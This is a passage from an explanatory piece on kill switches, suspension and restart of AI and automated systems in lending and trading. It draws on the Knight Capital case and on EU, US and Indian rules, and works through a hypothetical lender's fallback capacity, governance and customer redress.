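Trading firms have the most detailed rules on stopping a system, because their losses can grow within seconds. Under the EU's 2017 regulation on algorithmic trading, an investment firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, using a "kill functionality". Software must also count how many times a trading strategy repeats and disable the system after a set number of repeats. A designated employee must then switch it back on. Alerts must reach staff within five seconds of the event that triggers them.

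In the United States, Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with direct market access to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders that would put the firm over preset capital limits. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

The Reserve Bank of India's draft extended the idea to all AI models, calling for ways to override, suspend or deactivate a model, "including kill-switch arrangements". EconoTimes reports that under the final guidance of December 2026, people should be able to intervene, override, suspend or deactivate a system. EconoTimes does not use the term "kill switch", but an Indian lender would need one in practice to meet that expectation.

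### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital could not stop its trading software for about 45 minutes. The case is probably the best-documented example of a financial firm that had warnings, limits and capable staff but no procedure for switching a system off, although the software was not AI. The SEC describes the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the findings.

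Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted completed trades and did not retest Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was filled.

In July 2012, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers. The new code reused a switch that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and Knight had no procedure requiring a colleague to check the work. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, and the eighth started Power Peg.

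The eighth server kept sending orders because it did not detect that it had already filled them. Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. It ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions, or about $10 million for each minute the fault had lasted.

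Knight's staff had several chances to prevent or stop this:

- From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30.
- The unwanted positions accumulated in an account with a limit of $2 million, but the limit was not linked to any control that could block orders. At the average pace that morning, the positions passed $2 million in about a second.
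- Senior staff saw the positions growing soon after the market opened. The monitoring screen did not show the account's limit or raise an alarm, and its figures were late because of the heavy trading.
- Knight had no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, so its technicians tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then started Power Peg too.

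The last mistake is the most relevant to other firms. The technicians didn't need to understand the fault to disconnect the router, but no rule required them to stop first and investigate afterwards, so they looked for the cause, as technicians usually do. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies in one trading group, so it knew how to build them.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under Rule 15c3-5 (SEC, 2013), less than 3% of what the fault had cost.

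### Sizing the fallback before it is needed

Knight could have disconnected its router in seconds, though it would have lost some business. A lender that switches off its loan-decision system still has 10,000 applications to decide each month. In its draft, the Reserve Bank of India asks firms to plan for models that fail or become unavailable, with fallbacks such as manual work, a substitute model or a back-up arrangement. It leaves firms to work out how much capacity the fallback needs.

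The example lender's 20 officers work about 140 hours a month each, or 2,800 hours in total.

| Arrangement | Cases for officers a month | Hours at 15 minutes a case | Hours at 30 minutes a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 2,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Officers decide all self-employed cases | 2,800 | 700 | 1,400 |
| AI may approve alone but not refuse | 5,440 | 1,360 | 2,720 |
| Full suspension | 10,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |

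At 15 minutes a case, the officers could barely manage a full suspension, and only if they dropped almost all their other work. At 30 minutes, they would need 5,000 hours but have 2,800. The longest they could take is 16.8 minutes a case.

If each case takes 30 minutes, the officers can decide 5,600 applications a month, and the queue grows by 4,400 each month. American lenders generally have to notify applicants of a decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the officers work through the queue in order, anyone who applies more than about 38 days after the suspension begins will wait longer than that, which would create a new legal problem for the lender.

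A lender that discovers this on the day of a suspension will probably rush the cases or keep the faulty system running. It has better options if it prepares in advance:

- It could validate the ten-fact scorecard that the auditors built for comparison and let it decide clear cases. The scorecard would have to decide at least 4,400 applications a month.
- It could keep the previous version of the model ready. This helps only if the fault came with the latest update, and the vendor may no longer support the old version.
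- It could train 16 employees from other departments, which would give it the 36 officers it needs at 30 minutes a case.
- It could stop advertising loans, so that fewer people apply.

The lender also needs to know how long officers take to decide a case without the AI. Officers who have always seen a recommendation may be slower than they expect. Once a quarter, the lender could time them as they decide a day's sample of 100 applications without the system. A plan that assumes 15 minutes per case will fail if the average is 26.

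### When stopping does more harm than continuing

Suspending an AI system can also lead to wrong decisions, because the people who take over its cases make mistakes. Suppose an AI decides 8,000 cases a month alone, 800 of them from self-employed applicants. A fault makes it get 160 of those 800 wrong, and it gets 0.5% of the other 7,200 wrong. Officers would get 3% wrong in either group.

| Response | Wrong decisions among the 8,000 | Added to the queue each month, at 30 minutes a case |
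|---|---|---|
| Continue unchanged | 196 | 0 |
| Officers decide the self-employed cases | 60 | 0 |
| Suspend the whole system | 240, once officers have decided them all | 4,400 |

On these figures, suspending the whole system causes more wrong decisions than leaving the fault alone, and it also makes thousands of people wait. The restriction is far better than either, but it works only because the lender knows whom the fault affects. If auditors find that 2% of decisions are wrong but can't see a pattern, the lender doesn't know which cases to send to the officers, and the argument for suspension becomes stronger.

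The distribution of errors matters as well as the total. Under the table's assumptions, one in five self-employed applicants gets a wrong decision if the system continues, whereas the officers' errors would be spread across all types of applicant. If the fault amounts to unlawful discrimination, the lender can't justify it by pointing out that the officers would make more mistakes overall.

It also matters whether the lender can undo the harm. The lender can offer a wrongly refused applicant a new decision next month, but it can't recover a loan that its AI agent has paid into a thief's account. Stopping the agent's payments also causes little disruption, because the lender can still let it look up accounts and draft replies.

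Switching off a fraud-detection system can itself cause losses. The lender's system finds about 30 fraudulent applications a month. If nothing replaced it and the lender paid out $8,000 on each, a month's suspension could cost $240,000. The lender's policy should therefore set a safe state for each system. For this one, analysts might check every application above $5,000 by hand.

### Who can stop the system

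The head of lending answers for the loan-decision system but should not be the only person who can stop it. This person also has lending targets, and may want another week of data before acting.

A board committee would be more independent, but it may take days to meet. If the lender found a fault on a Friday evening and waited until Monday morning to act, the AI could decide more than 600 applications in the meantime. Internal audit has the independence and the evidence, but an auditor who suspended a system would be making a management decision and would later have to audit its consequences.

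It is best to make a system easy to suspend and hard to restart. At the example lender, either the head of lending or the head of risk could suspend the system alone, and a duty manager could do so at night and at weekends. Both heads would have to agree to restart it. Internal audit could require a written decision from them within 24 hours, and could take the matter to the audit committee if it disagreed with that decision. Under the EU's trading regulation, compliance staff must have access to the kill functionality or be able to reach someone who does.

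People with this power may use it too readily, and each unnecessary suspension harms applicants. The thresholds reduce this risk, and a time limit would reduce it further. A suspension by one person could lapse after five working days unless the other head or the audit committee confirmed it. The risk that people will wait too long is probably greater, because an employee is more likely to face awkward questions for stopping a profitable system than for waiting. The policy should therefore protect anyone who suspends a system in good faith, even if the alarm proves false.

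The lender also needs the technical means to suspend the model. If it has to ask its vendor to switch the model off, the vendor controls the suspension. The lender should be able to disconnect the model itself, and should practise this twice a year. The practice should include an application that is halfway through the process, because in a real suspension the system might otherwise lose such an application or send the applicant two letters.

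### Bringing the system back

The first condition for restarting a system is finding the cause. Firms can interpret this narrowly, as Knight did. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to generate real price quotes, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. Ten months later, one of them did. If the example lender finds that a warning about self-employed applicants never reached its officers, it should check what happened to the validators' other warnings.

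Investigators should save a copy of the system before they change anything. Article 73 of the AI Act bars a provider from altering a system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, unless it informs the authorities first. Refitting the model on new data may destroy evidence that switching it off would preserve.

**Retesting.** The lender then tests the repaired system on cases that the developers didn't use for the repair. If they adjusted the model until it correctly decided the 18 wrongly refused applications in the auditors' sample, retesting it on those files can't show whether the repair works on other applications. Validators should also repeat the tests that the old version passed, because a repair for one type of applicant can harm another.

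**Independent sign-off.** Someone who didn't make the repair must confirm that it works. At the lender, the validators test the system, and internal audit checks that it has met every condition for returning. The heads of lending and risk then decide whether to reinstate it. If the fault broke the law, the audit committee decides instead.

The SEC required Knight to hire an independent consultant, acceptable to the SEC's staff, to review its software development, automated limits and incident response. The consultant had to send the report to Knight and the SEC at the same time, so Knight couldn't ask for changes before the SEC saw it. The example lender's audit committee could receive its validators' report on the same terms.

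A lender can bring a repaired AI back in stages. Suppose the officers have been deciding all the self-employed cases. For two weeks, the AI scores these applications without showing the officers the results, and the validators compare its scores with the officers' decisions. The AI then starts to decide one in ten of the 800 applications it used to decide alone, and the lender should choose these 80 at random.

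An officer reads each of the 80 decisions before the letter goes out, which takes about 40 hours in total. If the repair failed and one in five decisions is still wrong, the chance that the first 14 are all correct is 0.8¹⁴, or about 4%. At roughly four cases a day, the lender would very probably discover the failure within a week, before it had harmed anyone. If the results are good, the AI decides half the cases the next month and all of them the month after.

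After a full suspension, a slow restart is harder to staff. If the AI decided 800 applications a month, the officers would still have to decide 9,200, far more than they can handle at 30 minutes each. The lender would have to use shorter stages or keep its fallback scorecard running.

A restriction also needs an end date. Without one, a temporary rule that a second officer checks every refusal can easily stay in place for years after everyone has forgotten the reason for it. If the head of lending can't show by the end date that the system meets the conditions for its return, the lender should consider retiring the system.

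### Redress for customers already harmed

Repairing a system improves its decisions about new applicants but doesn't help people already harmed by its mistakes, like the electrician. In the self-employed case, the auditors estimated that about 200 of the 660 refusals were wrong. If the lender waited for complaints and one in 20 of these people complained, it would hear from about ten.

The Reserve Bank of India's draft says that a firm's complaints procedure should cover complaints about models that affect customers. The lender should also look for affected customers who don't complain. It can use the decision log to list everyone the fault may have affected. The list should be complete before the system returns, because staff will have other priorities afterwards. They can continue re-examining the files after the restart.

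A new decision may not be enough. Suppose the electrician was refused $12,000 in March at 14% interest and borrowed it elsewhere at 24%. Over three years of equal monthly payments, the second loan costs him about $2,180 more. The lender could offer to refinance the loan at 14% and pay him the extra interest he has already been charged. It should apply the rules from March, because he might not qualify if its policy has since become stricter, and he would be in that position only because the lender refused him the first time.

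Some faults harm people by getting them approved for loans they can't afford. This happens when the model underestimates the risk in its highest band, and few of these borrowers will think of themselves as victims of a faulty model. The lender can't undo these loans, but it can contact borrowers who have fallen behind, cancel their late fees, offer lower payments and correct any unfair default it has reported to a credit bureau.
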